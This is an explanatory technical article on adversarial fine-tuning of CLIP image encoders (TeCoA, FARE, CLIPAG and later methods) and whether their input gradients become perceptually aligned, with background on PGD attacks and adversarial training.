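# Perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially robust CLIP encoders

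## What are CLIP, input gradients and adversarial training?

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training), introduced by OpenAI in 2021, is a pair of neural networks that scores how well an image matches a piece of text. The image encoder turns the image into a list of numbers, the text encoder does the same for the text, and the score compares the two lists. The score is a differentiable function of the pixels, so for any image and text a computer can calculate the input gradient, which is the set of small colour changes to the image that would raise the score fastest.

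In CLIP as OpenAI released it, the input gradient looks like static. Adversarial fine-tuning trains the image encoder further so that it resists small malicious changes to its input. Afterwards, the gradient for a given text may show shapes that people associate with that text. Such gradients are called "perceptually aligned". This raises three questions. Do CLIP's gradients become recognizable after this training? Can someone make an image from a text by following them, without an image generator? And how much does the training reduce zero-shot accuracy, meaning CLIP's accuracy at sorting images into classes that it knows only from a text description?

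### How CLIP scores an image against a text

OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. *CLIPScore* (Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues, 2021) describes one widely used version, ViT-B/32. Its image encoder is a vision transformer, a network that splits a 224 by 224 pixel image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and processes them together through 12 layers. It outputs the image's embedding, a vector of 512 numbers. The text encoder also outputs 512 numbers, so images and texts are points in the same space.

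CLIP compares an image embedding $u$ with a text embedding $v$ by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The value depends only on the angle between the two vectors. In theory it ranges from −1 to 1, but Hessel and colleagues never observed a negative value and generally saw values between 0 and about 0.4. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a natural photograph that fits a vague prompt such as "an image of a cat" typically scores about 0.3, while white noise scores about 0.25 on the same prompt. A single CLIP score therefore means little until it is compared with the scores of other texts or images.

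Training produces this ordering through a contrastive loss, set out in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP. Each training step takes a batch of $N$ image–caption pairs and fills an $N \times N$ table with the cosine similarity $s_{ij}$ of image $i$ and caption $j$. The true pairs lie on the diagonal. The loss is low when each diagonal entry stands out in its row (the right caption for this image) and in its column (the right image for this caption):

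$$\mathcal{L}=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right]$$

The temperature $\tau$ is a small number, learned along with the network, that magnifies differences between similarities. With $\tau = 0.01$, a caption whose cosine similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than another's gets $e^5 \approx 148$ times the probability. OpenAI used batches of 32,768 pairs, so the model had to distinguish each image's correct caption from 32,767 wrong ones.

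The same comparison turns CLIP into a classifier without any further training. In an example from OpenAI's *CLIP* announcement, separating dogs from cats means embedding the captions "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", then assigning each picture to the caption with the higher similarity. This is called zero-shot classification because the model has had no labelled examples from the task. The best original CLIP model reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes. That matched the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled pictures. However, CLIP reached only 88% on handwritten digits, which people read almost perfectly, and its accuracy can vary with the wording of the prompt. CLIP is useful because it works on a broad range of tasks, but further training on a narrower set of images can damage that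 breadth.

### The input gradient and gradient ascent

The score for an image $x$ and a text $t$ is $S(x,t)=\cos(f(x),g(t))$, where $f$ is the image encoder and $g$ is the text encoder. The input gradient, $\nabla_x S(x,t)$, is the derivative of the score with respect to every colour value in the image. A 224 by 224 pixel image with three colour channels has 150,528 such values, and the gradient has one entry for each, so it has the same shape as the image. A positive entry for a pixel's red value means that increasing that value slightly would raise the match with the text. Backpropagation, which normally computes how to adjust a network's weights, also computes this gradient, with the weights held fixed and the image treated as the variable.

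Gradient ascent repeats the adjustment many times with a step size $\alpha$:

$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\nabla_x S(x_k,t)$$

After each step, the program clips the colour values to the range a picture allows. On original CLIP, this loop raises the score very effectively but doesn't produce a recognisable picture of the prompt. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and raised the similarity above 0.6, twice what a matching photograph gets. By their measure of effective dimension, the resulting images varied along more than 135,000 of the 150,528 available dimensions, compared with about 20 for real photographs of the same kind of scene. A string of random letters as the prompt gave the same picture as "a photo of a bedroom". An enormous number of images thus score very highly for a text they have nothing to do with, and nothing in the loop steers towards the few that a person would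 accept as a match.

People who wanted to make art with CLIP ran into this problem early. *CLIPAG* (Ganz and Elad, 2023) lists their workarounds. Some programs used CLIP to steer a pretrained image generator, others used it to place curves on a canvas instead of setting pixels, and many averaged the gradient over randomly altered copies of the image, a technique called multiview augmentation.

### Adversarial examples

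An image that has gone through a few steps of this kind, in a direction chosen to make the model wrong, is an adversarial example. In the notation of Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, it is an image $x+\delta$ that the classifier gets wrong although the perturbation $\delta$ belongs to a set $\Delta$ of permitted changes. An untargeted attack seeks any wrong answer, a targeted attack a particular one. Ideally $\Delta$ would hold every change that leaves a human observer's answer as it was. Nobody can write that set down, so researchers substitute a limit on size, the perturbation budget $\epsilon$, and measure it in one of two ways:

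- The L∞ (L-infinity) norm is the largest change to any single colour value. With values between 0 and 1, a budget of 8/255 lets every value move by up to 8 of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file.
- The L2 norm is the total length of the change, $\sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$. Ganz and Elad use a budget of 1.5 for images of 224 by 224 pixels, which comes to roughly 1/255 per value when the change is spread evenly.

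An attacker with an L2 budget can concentrate the change in a few values. With a budget of 1.5, two colour values could go all the way from 0 to 1 if every other value stayed the same. An L∞ budget prevents this by limiting how far each value can move, but it allows all 150,528 values to move by that limit at once.

Changing pixel values by just one step in 255 can matter because the small effects add up across the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows this with a simple model, a weighted sum $w\cdot x$ of the pixel values. The attacker adds $\epsilon$ to each value with a positive weight and subtracts $\epsilon$ from each value with a negative weight. Each change raises the sum, and together they raise it by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average absolute weight and $n$ is the number of values.

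Take $n = 150{,}528$, let every weight be either +0.01 or −0.01, and set $\epsilon = 1/255$. The score rises by

$$\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9$$

Suppose this model answers "dog" whenever the score is above zero, and a photograph of a cat scores −3. The altered photograph scores about +2.9, so the model answers "dog", although no one could see the difference. If coin flips determined the signs of the changes instead, the changes would mostly cancel, and the score would typically move by about 0.015. The effect also depends on the number of pixels. On a picture of 32 by 32 pixels with the same weights and budget, even the aligned change adds only 0.12.

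A deep network may behave like a weighted sum over short distances. Goodfellow and colleagues took this to be the main cause of adversarial examples and built an attack on it, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step of size $\epsilon$ along the sign of the loss gradient. With $\epsilon = 0.25$ on handwritten digits, which leaves the strokes easy to read, the attack drove one network to an error rate of 89.4%. Their explanation is less well supported. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the linearity assumption and found that an image and its adversarial version do not lie in the same linear region of the network, and that the network's slope changes more often along the attack direction than along a random one. The arithmetic above is best read as an account of how tiny changes can add up. Researchers still disagree about why trained networks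 are so vulnerable to them.

Stronger attacks take several smaller steps. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of the field. Despite the name it climbs, because the attacker wants the loss to go up:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
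2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every colour value.
3. Take a small step that increases the loss. Under an L∞ budget the step follows the sign of each gradient entry; under L2 it follows the gradient itself, usually rescaled to a fixed length.
4. Project back into the budget. Under L∞, cut any change larger than $\epsilon$ down to $\epsilon$; under L2, shrink the whole perturbation if its length exceeds $\epsilon$. Keep all colour values within the valid range.
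5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly when someone attacks them within the budget. A published robust accuracy is an upper bound, as Salvatore and colleagues point out, because a better attack may turn up later. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around individual test images, and the runs ended at nearly the same loss with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD.

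### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train on the attacks. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in\Delta} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss. The inner maximum finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most, and the outer minimum chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. In practice, training alternates between the two. PGD attacks a batch of images with the weights held fixed, an ordinary training step updates the weights on the attacked images, and PGD then attacks the next batch using the new weights. Adversarial fine-tuning applies the same loop to a network that has already been trained normally, as Ganz and Elad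 did with CLIP.

Training has to include worst-case changes to the images. Goodfellow and colleagues cut the error rate under their one-step attack from 89.4% to 17.9% by training on adversarial examples. When they trained on images with random changes of the same size, the error rate under attack was still 86.2%, as expected, because the effects of random changes tend to cancel out.

Adversarial training takes more computation than ordinary training because each update needs several extra passes through the network to build the attack. Mądry and colleagues also found that resisting strong attacks takes a considerably larger network than classifying clean images does. Even then, their model for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, kept only 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks they tried. A more serious problem is that adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy.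 In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that no training method can avoid this loss in some settings. In their artificial task, one feature agrees with the label 95% of the time and is hard to disturb, while many others are each weakly correlated with the label and can be reversed by a small perturbation. Combining the weak features gives nearly perfect clean accuracy, but any classifier that reaches 99% this way has a robust accuracy of at most 19%. A classifier that uses only the robust feature gets 95% for both clean and robust accuracy. Real photographs may not have this structure, and Tsipras and colleagues present the task as a possible explanation for the drop seen in practice.

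### Perceptually aligned gradients

Perceptually aligned gradients (PAG) are input gradients in which people can recognize features of a given class or text. Tsipras and colleagues noticed them in adversarially trained image classifiers, whose gradients followed edges and other visible features of the picture, while those of ordinary classifiers looked like noise. In 2023, Ganz and Elad looked for the same effect in CLIP and named their fine-tuned model CLIPAG. TeCoA and FARE are two other ways of making CLIP's image encoder robust.

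The definition depends on human judgement. As of 2023, according to Ganz and colleagues, the field had no quantitative measure of the property, and there can be no single correct answer to compare against, because there are many sensible ways to make a picture look more like a dog. Researchers therefore check for PAG by eye. They either display the gradient as an image, or run a targeted attack with a budget far larger than any used in training and see whether features of the target appear. The second check is more demanding because the gradients must stay meaningful over many steps, and it is close to generating an image.

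### Scores for generated images

Once someone produces whole images this way, three automatic scores come into play:

- **Fréchet Inception Distance (FID)** compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, defined it by passing both sets through Inception, an ImageNet classifier, and measuring the distance between the means and covariances of the resulting features; lower is better.
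- **Inception Score**, introduced in *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), uses the classifier's output labels. It is high when the classifier is confident about each image and the images together cover many classes, but it makes no comparison with real pictures.
- **CLIPScore**, from Hessel and colleagues, is 2.5 times the cosine similarity between an image and its caption, with negative values set to zero. Some papers report a CLIP similarity of this kind as CLIPSIM; higher is better.

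FID scores a collection of images and can mislead about the individual images in it. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, examined an image generator whose FID rose, meaning it got worse, as the generator took more steps per image, even though the images scored higher on a model of human preference. Two thirds of the increase came from the generated images drifting towards simpler scenes with a single subject, unlike the reference photographs.

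CLIPScore has a more direct problem when CLIP itself guided the image, because the optimization has already raised the quantity that the score reports, or a closely related one. Hessel and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 so that scores would fall roughly between 0 and 1. The images that Salvatore and colleagues pushed past a similarity of 0.6, for both real prompts and random letters, would score about 1.5.

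## How is CLIP's image encoder made robust?

Adversarial training requires a correct answer for each attacked image. For an ordinary classifier, this is the image's label. CLIP can compare an image with any text, so each method for making it robust has to define the correct answer. TeCoA uses the name of the photograph's class, FARE uses the embedding that the original CLIP gave the unaltered photograph, and CLIPAG uses the photograph's caption. All three methods build attacks with projected gradient descent (PGD) during training and change only the image encoder.

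In the formulas below, $f_\theta$ is the image encoder being fine-tuned, $f_0$ is a frozen copy of the original image encoder, and $g$ is the frozen text encoder.

### TeCoA: the class name as the target

Mao, Geng and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, short for text-guided contrastive adversarial training. It starts from CLIP's zero-shot classifier for ImageNet, with one text for each class name, $t_1,\dots,t_{1000}$. For a photograph $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

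$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}=-\log\frac{e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t_y))/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t_k))/\tau}}$$

PGD computes the perturbation $\delta$, with its L∞ norm limited to $\epsilon$, so this is ordinary adversarial training of a 1,000-way classifier whose last-layer weights are text embeddings.

Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which keeps CLIP's weights fixed and learns a small addition to the encoder's input. It worked better than fine-tuning when training used no text, but worse with the text-guided loss. Later work mostly builds on the fine-tuned version.

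The name TeCoA covers models trained in quite different ways. Mao and colleagues fine-tuned the small ViT-B/32 encoder for 10 epochs (passes through ImageNet) with 2 PGD steps and a budget of 1/255. In *Robust CLIP* (2024), Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues retrained TeCoA as a baseline for their own method, FARE. They used ViT-L/14, a larger encoder that cuts the picture into 256 patches instead of 49, because popular vision-language models such as LLaVA use it to encode images. They trained for 2 epochs with 10 PGD steps of size 1/255, the AdamW optimizer, a peak learning rate of $10^{-5}$ and batches of 128 images.

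Both schedules use 20 attack steps per photograph, but the older one spreads them over ten training passes and the newer one over two. Each photograph therefore contributes to only two weight updates in the newer schedule, with stronger attacks behind them. Schlarmann and colleagues reasoned that short training might need stronger attacks to compensate. To check that their schedule was fair to TeCoA, they also trained a ViT-B/32 at the original budget of 1/255, and it was about 16 percentage points more accurate on clean ImageNet photographs than the model Mao and colleagues had released. A result for "TeCoA" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which schedule produced the model.

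The number in names such as TeCoA4 and FARE2 gives the attack radius used in training, in units of 1/255, so TeCoA4 was trained at 4/255 and FARE2 at 2/255. According to its Hugging Face model card, TeCoA2 is a ViT-L/14 that started from OpenAI's weights and was trained on ImageNet with an L∞ radius of 2/255. The number doesn't indicate how many PGD steps were used or the radius in later tests. Schlarmann and colleagues also tested the models trained at 2/255 against attacks of 4/255.

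TeCoA's loss keeps ImageNet photographs closest to the right one of 1,000 class names. Nothing in it refers to the original encoder, which leaves room for several kinds of drift:

- **Other texts.** The similarity between a photograph and "a rainy street at night" can change a great deal while the ranking of the class names stays correct. Schlarmann and colleagues blame this for TeCoA's losses on datasets other than ImageNet.
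- **Differences within a class.** A sleeping puppy and a running greyhound may share the target "a photo of a dog". Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, warn that matching many images to one text can damage the encoder.
- **Length.** Cosine similarity ignores the length of an embedding, so fine-tuning can stretch or shrink embeddings arbitrarily. This harms vision-language models that read the embedding without normalizing it.

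The change in embedding length does not affect the gradients studied here. If fine-tuning multiplied each embedding $f(x)$ by a positive factor $\alpha(x)$, the factor would cancel in the cosine. The score would remain the same function of the pixels, so its gradient would not change.

### FARE: the original embedding as the target

FARE (Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings) uses neither labels nor text. Schlarmann and colleagues asked that the new encoder, when shown an attacked image, output what the original encoder outputs for the clean one:

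$$L_{\text{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\|f_\theta(x+\delta)-f_0(x)\|_2^2$$

At the start of training, $f_\theta$ and $f_0$ are identical, so the loss on a clean image and its gradient are both zero. An attack starting there would have no direction to follow, so it has to start from a slightly perturbed image. PGD then pushes the embedding as far as it can from its original position, and the weight update pulls it back. If the worst-case loss reached zero on every training image, the new encoder would match the original on the clean images, and no permitted perturbation would move their embeddings.

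FARE can train on any set of images, but Schlarmann and colleagues chose ImageNet so that the results would be comparable with TeCoA, and they used the same settings as for their TeCoA models. They estimate that this takes about 0.2% of the compute used to train CLIP. That is consistent with the number of image passes. FARE runs 2 epochs over 1.28 million images, with 10 attack passes and 1 training pass each, for about 28 million passes, while OpenAI's 32 epochs over 400 million images make 12.8 billion. In trials with a ViT-B/32, a learning rate ten times higher increased robustness on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy on other datasets by about four points, so they kept the lower rate.

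Staying close to the original embedding also protects the scores for every text, including texts nobody thought of during training. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that for any text $t$,

$$|\cos(f_\theta(x),g(t))-\cos(f_0(x),g(t))|\le\frac{2}{\|f_0(x)\|}\,\|f_\theta(x)-f_0(x)\|$$

An embedding of length 10 that moves by 0.1 can therefore change its score with any text by at most 0.02. The bound is loose, though. FARE2's embeddings of clean ImageNet photographs moved by a root-mean-square distance of about 5.7. At that distance, the theorem guarantees a change below 0.05 only for embeddings longer than 220. The theorem gives a reason to want a small drift, but accuracy tests are needed to determine whether the actual drift is small enough.

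Schlarmann and colleagues measured the drift on 500 photographs, as the average squared distance from original CLIP's embedding of the clean picture:

| Encoder | Clean photograph | Attacked photograph (4/255) |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0 | 903.8 |
| TeCoA2 | 236.9 | 301.9 |
| TeCoA4 | 292.7 | 335.0 |
| FARE2 | 32.7 | 103.9 |
| FARE4 | 47.6 | 81.9 |

TeCoA4's embeddings are far from the original ones even without an attack. An attack moves them only a little further away, which suggests that they are fairly stable. FARE4's embeddings stay much closer to the original ones, both with and without an attack.

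Besides the harmless change in length, TeCoA turns the embeddings in new directions, which can change both the scores and their gradients. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Guan and Zhang, 2026) excluded differences in length by scaling all embeddings to length 1 before comparing them. For ViT-B/32 encoders trained at 2/255, the average squared distance on clean images was 0.444 for TeCoA and 0.161 for FARE. The squared distance between vectors of length 1 equals $2-2\cos$, so the average cosine between an image's original and fine-tuned embeddings was 0.78 for TeCoA and 0.92 for FARE.

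The two losses also produce different attacks. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025), in *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, attacked 10,000 ImageNet photographs with each loss and measured similarity in CLIP's embedding space. TeCoA's attack cut the image's similarity to its class name from 0.285 to 0.120 and left its similarity to the clean image at 0.597. FARE's attack reduced similarity to the class name less, to 0.170, but lowered similarity to the clean image to 0.271. So TeCoA trains an encoder to resist changes that hide the class, while FARE trains it to resist changes that move the embedding in any direction.

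### CLIPAG: the caption as the target

Ganz and Elad trained on pairs of images and captions, as OpenAI had. With the sign written out, their objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,t)}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le 1.5}\;-\cos(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,g(t))$$

The attack lowers the similarity between an image and its own caption, and the weight update raises it again on the attacked image. The formula covers only matching pairs, but Ganz and Elad present the method as an adversarial version of CLIP's contrastive training, which also uses the wrong captions in each batch. Without them, an encoder could do fairly well by giving every image the same embedding, somewhere in the middle of the caption embeddings.

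The training data came from four collections of captioned web images: SBU, CC3M, CC12M and LAION-400M. Ganz and Elad kept 4% of LAION-400M, about 16 million pairs, so that it would not outweigh the other three. They fine-tuned all 88 million parameters of a ViT-B/32 image encoder on eight A40 GPUs, with 5 PGD steps, a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and a weight decay of $10^{-4}$. They reached an effective batch size of 40,960 pairs by adding up the gradients from ten batches of 4,096 before each weight update.

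CLIPAG starts from a ViT-B/32 from OpenCLIP, an open-source reimplementation of CLIP, trained on the LAION-2B dataset, rather than from OpenAI's model. Its "original CLIP" is therefore a different network from the one used as the starting point for TeCoA2 and FARE2.

Ganz and Elad froze the text encoder to save computation, since by their count it holds half of the model's parameters, and to give the image encoder fixed, meaningful targets while the attacks disturb everything else.

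The perturbation budget is an L2 length of 1.5. If each of a picture's $n = 150{,}528$ colour values changes by the same amount $c$, the length of the whole change is

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{n\,c^2}=c\sqrt{n}\approx 388\,c$$

Setting this equal to 1.5 gives $c\approx 0.00387$. One step in 255 is 0.00392, so the budget allows every colour value to change by just under one step. By the same calculation, an L∞ budget of 1/255 allows a length of up to 1.52, and 4/255 allows 6.09. The largest perturbation in FARE4's training is therefore about four times as long as the largest in CLIPAG's, although only CLIPAG's attacker can concentrate the whole length on a few values.

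Ganz and Elad chose the small budget because they wanted recognizable gradients and were not trying to build a robust model, so a poor score against strong attacks would not mean that CLIPAG had failed in its aim. Fine-tuning CLIP on a modest number of machines risks catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned before. Attacked images increase the risk, because original CLIP handles them so badly that the weights may have to change a lot. Earlier work on classifiers had found that small budgets are enough to align gradients, and Ganz and Elad expected the same of CLIP, with less forgetting. They describe their budget as much smaller than is usual in robustness research. It is much smaller than FARE4's 4/255, but about the same as the budget used to train the first TeCoA model.

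Shorter runs with an L∞ budget of 2/255, and with two other encoder architectures, also gave satisfactory images. Ganz and Elad chose L2 and ViT-B/32 because they preferred how the images looked, not on the basis of measurements.

CLIPAG's loss, like TeCoA's, has no term that keeps the encoder close to the original. Training on captions preserves more of what the encoder represents than training on class names, because the caption of a beach photograph may mention the weather, the people and the colour of a towel, but the representation of anything the captions leave out can still change. Only the short training, low learning rate and small perturbation budget limit how far the encoder moves from its starting point, and they do so indirectly.

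| | TeCoA (Mao and colleagues) | TeCoA2, TeCoA4 | FARE2, FARE4 | CLIPAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target for the attacked image | Class name | Class name | Original embedding of the clean image | Caption |
| Data | ImageNet with labels | ImageNet with labels | ImageNet without labels | Four caption datasets |
| Image encoder | ViT-B/32 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-B/32 |
| Budget | L∞, 1/255 | L∞, 2/255 or 4/255 | L∞, 2/255 or 4/255 | L2, 1.5 |
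| PGD steps | 2 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Text encoder | Frozen | Frozen | Not used | Frozen |

TeCoA4 and FARE4 differ only in their loss, so any difference between their gradients must come from it. CLIPAG differs from both in loss, data, network size, starting weights and type of budget, so a comparison with it cannot show which of these affects the gradients.

### Recipes of 2025 and 2026

Later designs mostly try to combine TeCoA's text guidance with FARE's breadth. QT-AFT (Quality Text-guided Adversarial Fine-Tuning), by Waseda and colleagues, does this by adding FARE's loss to a contrastive loss on captions. ImageNet has no captions, so they used a vision-language model, InternVL-2.5-8B, to describe each image in about 50 words, roughly the most CLIP's text encoder can process. The attack then has to move the image away from both its original embedding and its description. Deleting the adjectives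 and adverbs from the captions lowered robust accuracy by about 1.5 points on average.

Xing and colleagues replaced ImageNet with one million image–caption pairs from LAION-400M. Their method, AdvFLYP, trains with CLIP's own contrastive loss and a frozen text encoder. This makes it the closest of these recipes to CLIPAG, though AdvFLYP's aim is robustness. TeCoA uses PGD to attack each image separately, while AdvFLYP uses it to optimize the perturbations for a whole batch together, because each image's loss also depends on the other images.

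Web captions are noisy, so Xing and colleagues added two penalties, one on the embedding of the attacked image and one on the probabilities that the model assigns to the captions in the batch. Each penalty keeps the new encoder's output for the attacked image close to both its output for the clean image and original CLIP's output for the same attacked image. They found that the embedding penalty mainly helps accuracy on clean images, while the probability penalty mainly helps robustness.

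*Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) had already added a penalty on changed probabilities to TeCoA's loss. Cui and colleagues worked out how this penalty differs from FARE's penalty on changed embeddings. If all embeddings are scaled to length 1 and an image's embedding changes by $\Delta r$, the score of a text with embedding $s$ changes by $s\cdot\Delta r$. A change perpendicular to $s$ therefore doesn't affect that text's score, while a change along $s_{\text{dog}}-s_{\text{cat}}$ can switch the prediction between dog and cat.

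The penalty on embeddings penalizes drift equally in every direction. For small drifts, the penalty on probabilities weights drift along the difference between two texts' embeddings in proportion to the product of the texts' original probabilities. Suppose the original CLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "dog", 0.09 for "wolf" and 0.001 each for "teapot" and "bicycle". The dog–wolf direction then gets a weight of 0.081, and the teapot–bicycle direction gets 0.000001. The penalty on probabilities therefore protects the distinctions that matter for that photograph, but only among the texts on the list.

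Cui and colleagues designed TRAG (Textual Response-Aware Guidance) to protect meaningful directions beyond the list. It works in four steps:

1. Take the 1,000 ImageNet class names and calculate how the text embedding of each would move if its word embeddings changed slightly.
2. Build a penalty for each name that is strongest in the directions where its text embedding moves most. These directions stand in for nearby meanings that no text on the list expresses.
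3. For each training photograph, average the 1,000 penalties, giving more weight to the names that original CLIP considers a good match.
4. Add the result to TeCoA's loss and fine-tune the image encoder as usual.

The first two steps take about six minutes and are done only once, and the fine-tuning takes about four hours on two consumer graphics cards. TRAG's embeddings were further from the original ones than FARE's, but its predictions under attack stayed closer to those of the original CLIP, so distance from the original embedding is an imperfect measure of how much a method preserves. But the more elaborate parts of the design seem to contribute little. Accuracy fell by less than one point when Cui and colleagues randomly assigned the penalties to the wrong class names, and adding a plain FARE-style penalty to TeCoA's loss also came within a point of the full method.

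Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, argue that FARE and Sim-CLIP, another adversarial fine-tuning method, limit how robust their encoders can become by keeping embeddings close to those of original CLIP. Both methods do this so that a language model trained on the old embeddings can use the new encoder without retraining. Malik and colleagues instead take encoders adversarially trained on web-scale image–text data and train the rest of the vision-language model to work with them.

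Another experiment tested how well a simple linear map could translate various robust encoders' outputs into CLIP's embedding space. Encoders with large-scale image–text training kept much more zero-shot robustness after translation than classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet alone. The image–text encoders had also seen far more data, so this experiment does not separate the benefit of text from that of scale.

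Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Double Visual Defense*, trained such an encoder, ΔCLIP, from scratch. They suspected that quick fine-tuning on ImageNet overfits. By their estimate, adversarial training often adds five to ten times the computation, which is why TeCoA and FARE only adapt a finished model. To limit the computation, they started with small images and weak attacks, going from 112 pixels a side with 2 PGD steps to 224 pixels with 3, and finally 336 pixels with 4. They trained on DataComp-1B, a web dataset, using equal parts original and machine-written captions. Here too, the text encoder learned from clean data first and stayed frozen during the adversarial training.

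LEAF (Levenshtein Efficient Adversarial Finetuning) makes the text encoder robust instead. *Robustness in Both Domains* (Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann et al., 2025) adapts FARE's loss to text, training the encoder to give a caption with a typo the embedding that the original CLIP gave the correct caption. Letters do not vary continuously as pixel values do, so PGD cannot search for the worst typo. The attack instead tries a space at each of 50 random positions and keeps the position that moves the embedding most. It then tries 50 random characters there and keeps the most damaging one. It may not create a new English word, since turning "cat" into "car" changes the caption's meaning. Without this rule, training with the strongest version of the attack lowered clean accuracy on ImageNet by about nine points.

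LEAF and FARE both train their encoders to stay close to the original CLIP's embeddings, so a LEAF text encoder works with a FARE image encoder even though the two were never trained together. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also tried to reconstruct text from its embedding by optimizing a text to match that embedding. They recovered more of the original words with LEAF than with the ordinary text encoder.

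## Do CLIP's gradients become recognizable after adversarial fine-tuning?

Ganz and Elad were the first to look for perceptually aligned gradients in a model that takes text as well as images. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 classes, so it has 1,000 gradients for any picture, while CLIP has one for every text someone can write. They compared gradients by eye, then replaced the original CLIP with CLIPAG in three existing art programs and checked whether the pictures improved.

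### The gradients side by side

The direct evidence is a figure in which Ganz and Elad paired texts with ImageNet photographs and some cartoons, and showed the input gradients for three versions of one ViT-B/32 network: original CLIP, original CLIP with randomized smoothing, and CLIPAG.

Original CLIP's gradients look like noise with a grid of squares over it, and have no visible connection to the text. The grid comes from the vision transformer's patches, each 32 by 32 pixels, which the network multiplies by the same matrix $W$. If $x_p$ holds the pixel values of patch $p$ and $h_p=Wx_p$ is the result, the gradient for that patch is

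$$\nabla_{x_p}S=W^\top\,\nabla_{h_p}S$$

Every square of the gradient is therefore a weighted sum of the same small patterns, the rows of $W$, with weights that can differ between squares. Neighboring squares need not match at their borders.

Randomized smoothing makes a network more robust without changing its weights. It replaces the encoder's output with an average over noisy copies of the image:

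$$\hat f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{n\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)}\left[f(x+n)\right]$$

The gradient then also reflects many noisy copies, so details that differ between copies tend to cancel out. Earlier work had found perceptually aligned gradients in image classifiers smoothed this way, which suggested that such gradients come with robustness in general, not just adversarial training. On CLIP, smoothing made the grid fainter and brought the gradients somewhat closer to the text, but CLIPAG's gradients matched the texts most clearly.

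The comparison with smoothing is less decisive than the one with the original CLIP. A larger $\sigma$ makes the model more robust but less accurate, and Ganz and Elad do not report the value they used. They also smoothed the original weights without first training them on noisy images. A better-tuned smoothed model might come closer to CLIPAG.

The figure also has no ratings from independent viewers and no count of how often the difference appears. A gradient can get its shape from the photograph rather than the text. If a picture of a dog and the text "a dog" give a dog-shaped gradient, the network may just be most sensitive along the outlines of whatever is in the picture. Comparing the gradients for "a dog" and "a teapot" on the same photograph would show whether the shape depends on the text. Starting from a canvas with no dog on it, as some of the art programs do, would also test this.

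### Why art programs needed workarounds

Frans, Soros and Witkowski (2021), in *CLIPDraw*, introduced a program that makes a drawing from a text by adjusting curves. It works as follows:

1. Scatter Bézier curves, which are smooth strokes defined by three to five control points, at random over a white canvas.
2. Turn the curves into pixels with a differentiable renderer, so that the gradient can pass back from the pixels to the curves.
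3. Make several copies of the drawing, each with a random shift in perspective and a random crop.
4. Add up the similarities between the copies and the text, and compute the gradient of the total.
5. Move the control points and adjust each curve's thickness, colour and opacity to raise the total, then repeat from the second step.

For their main comparison, Frans and colleagues used 256 curves, 8 copies and 250 steps. A curve with five control points has 15 adjustable numbers, so a drawing has at most 3,840, compared with 150,528 colour values in an ordinary input picture. Curves can form outlines and areas of colour, but they cannot set individual pixels to produce static.

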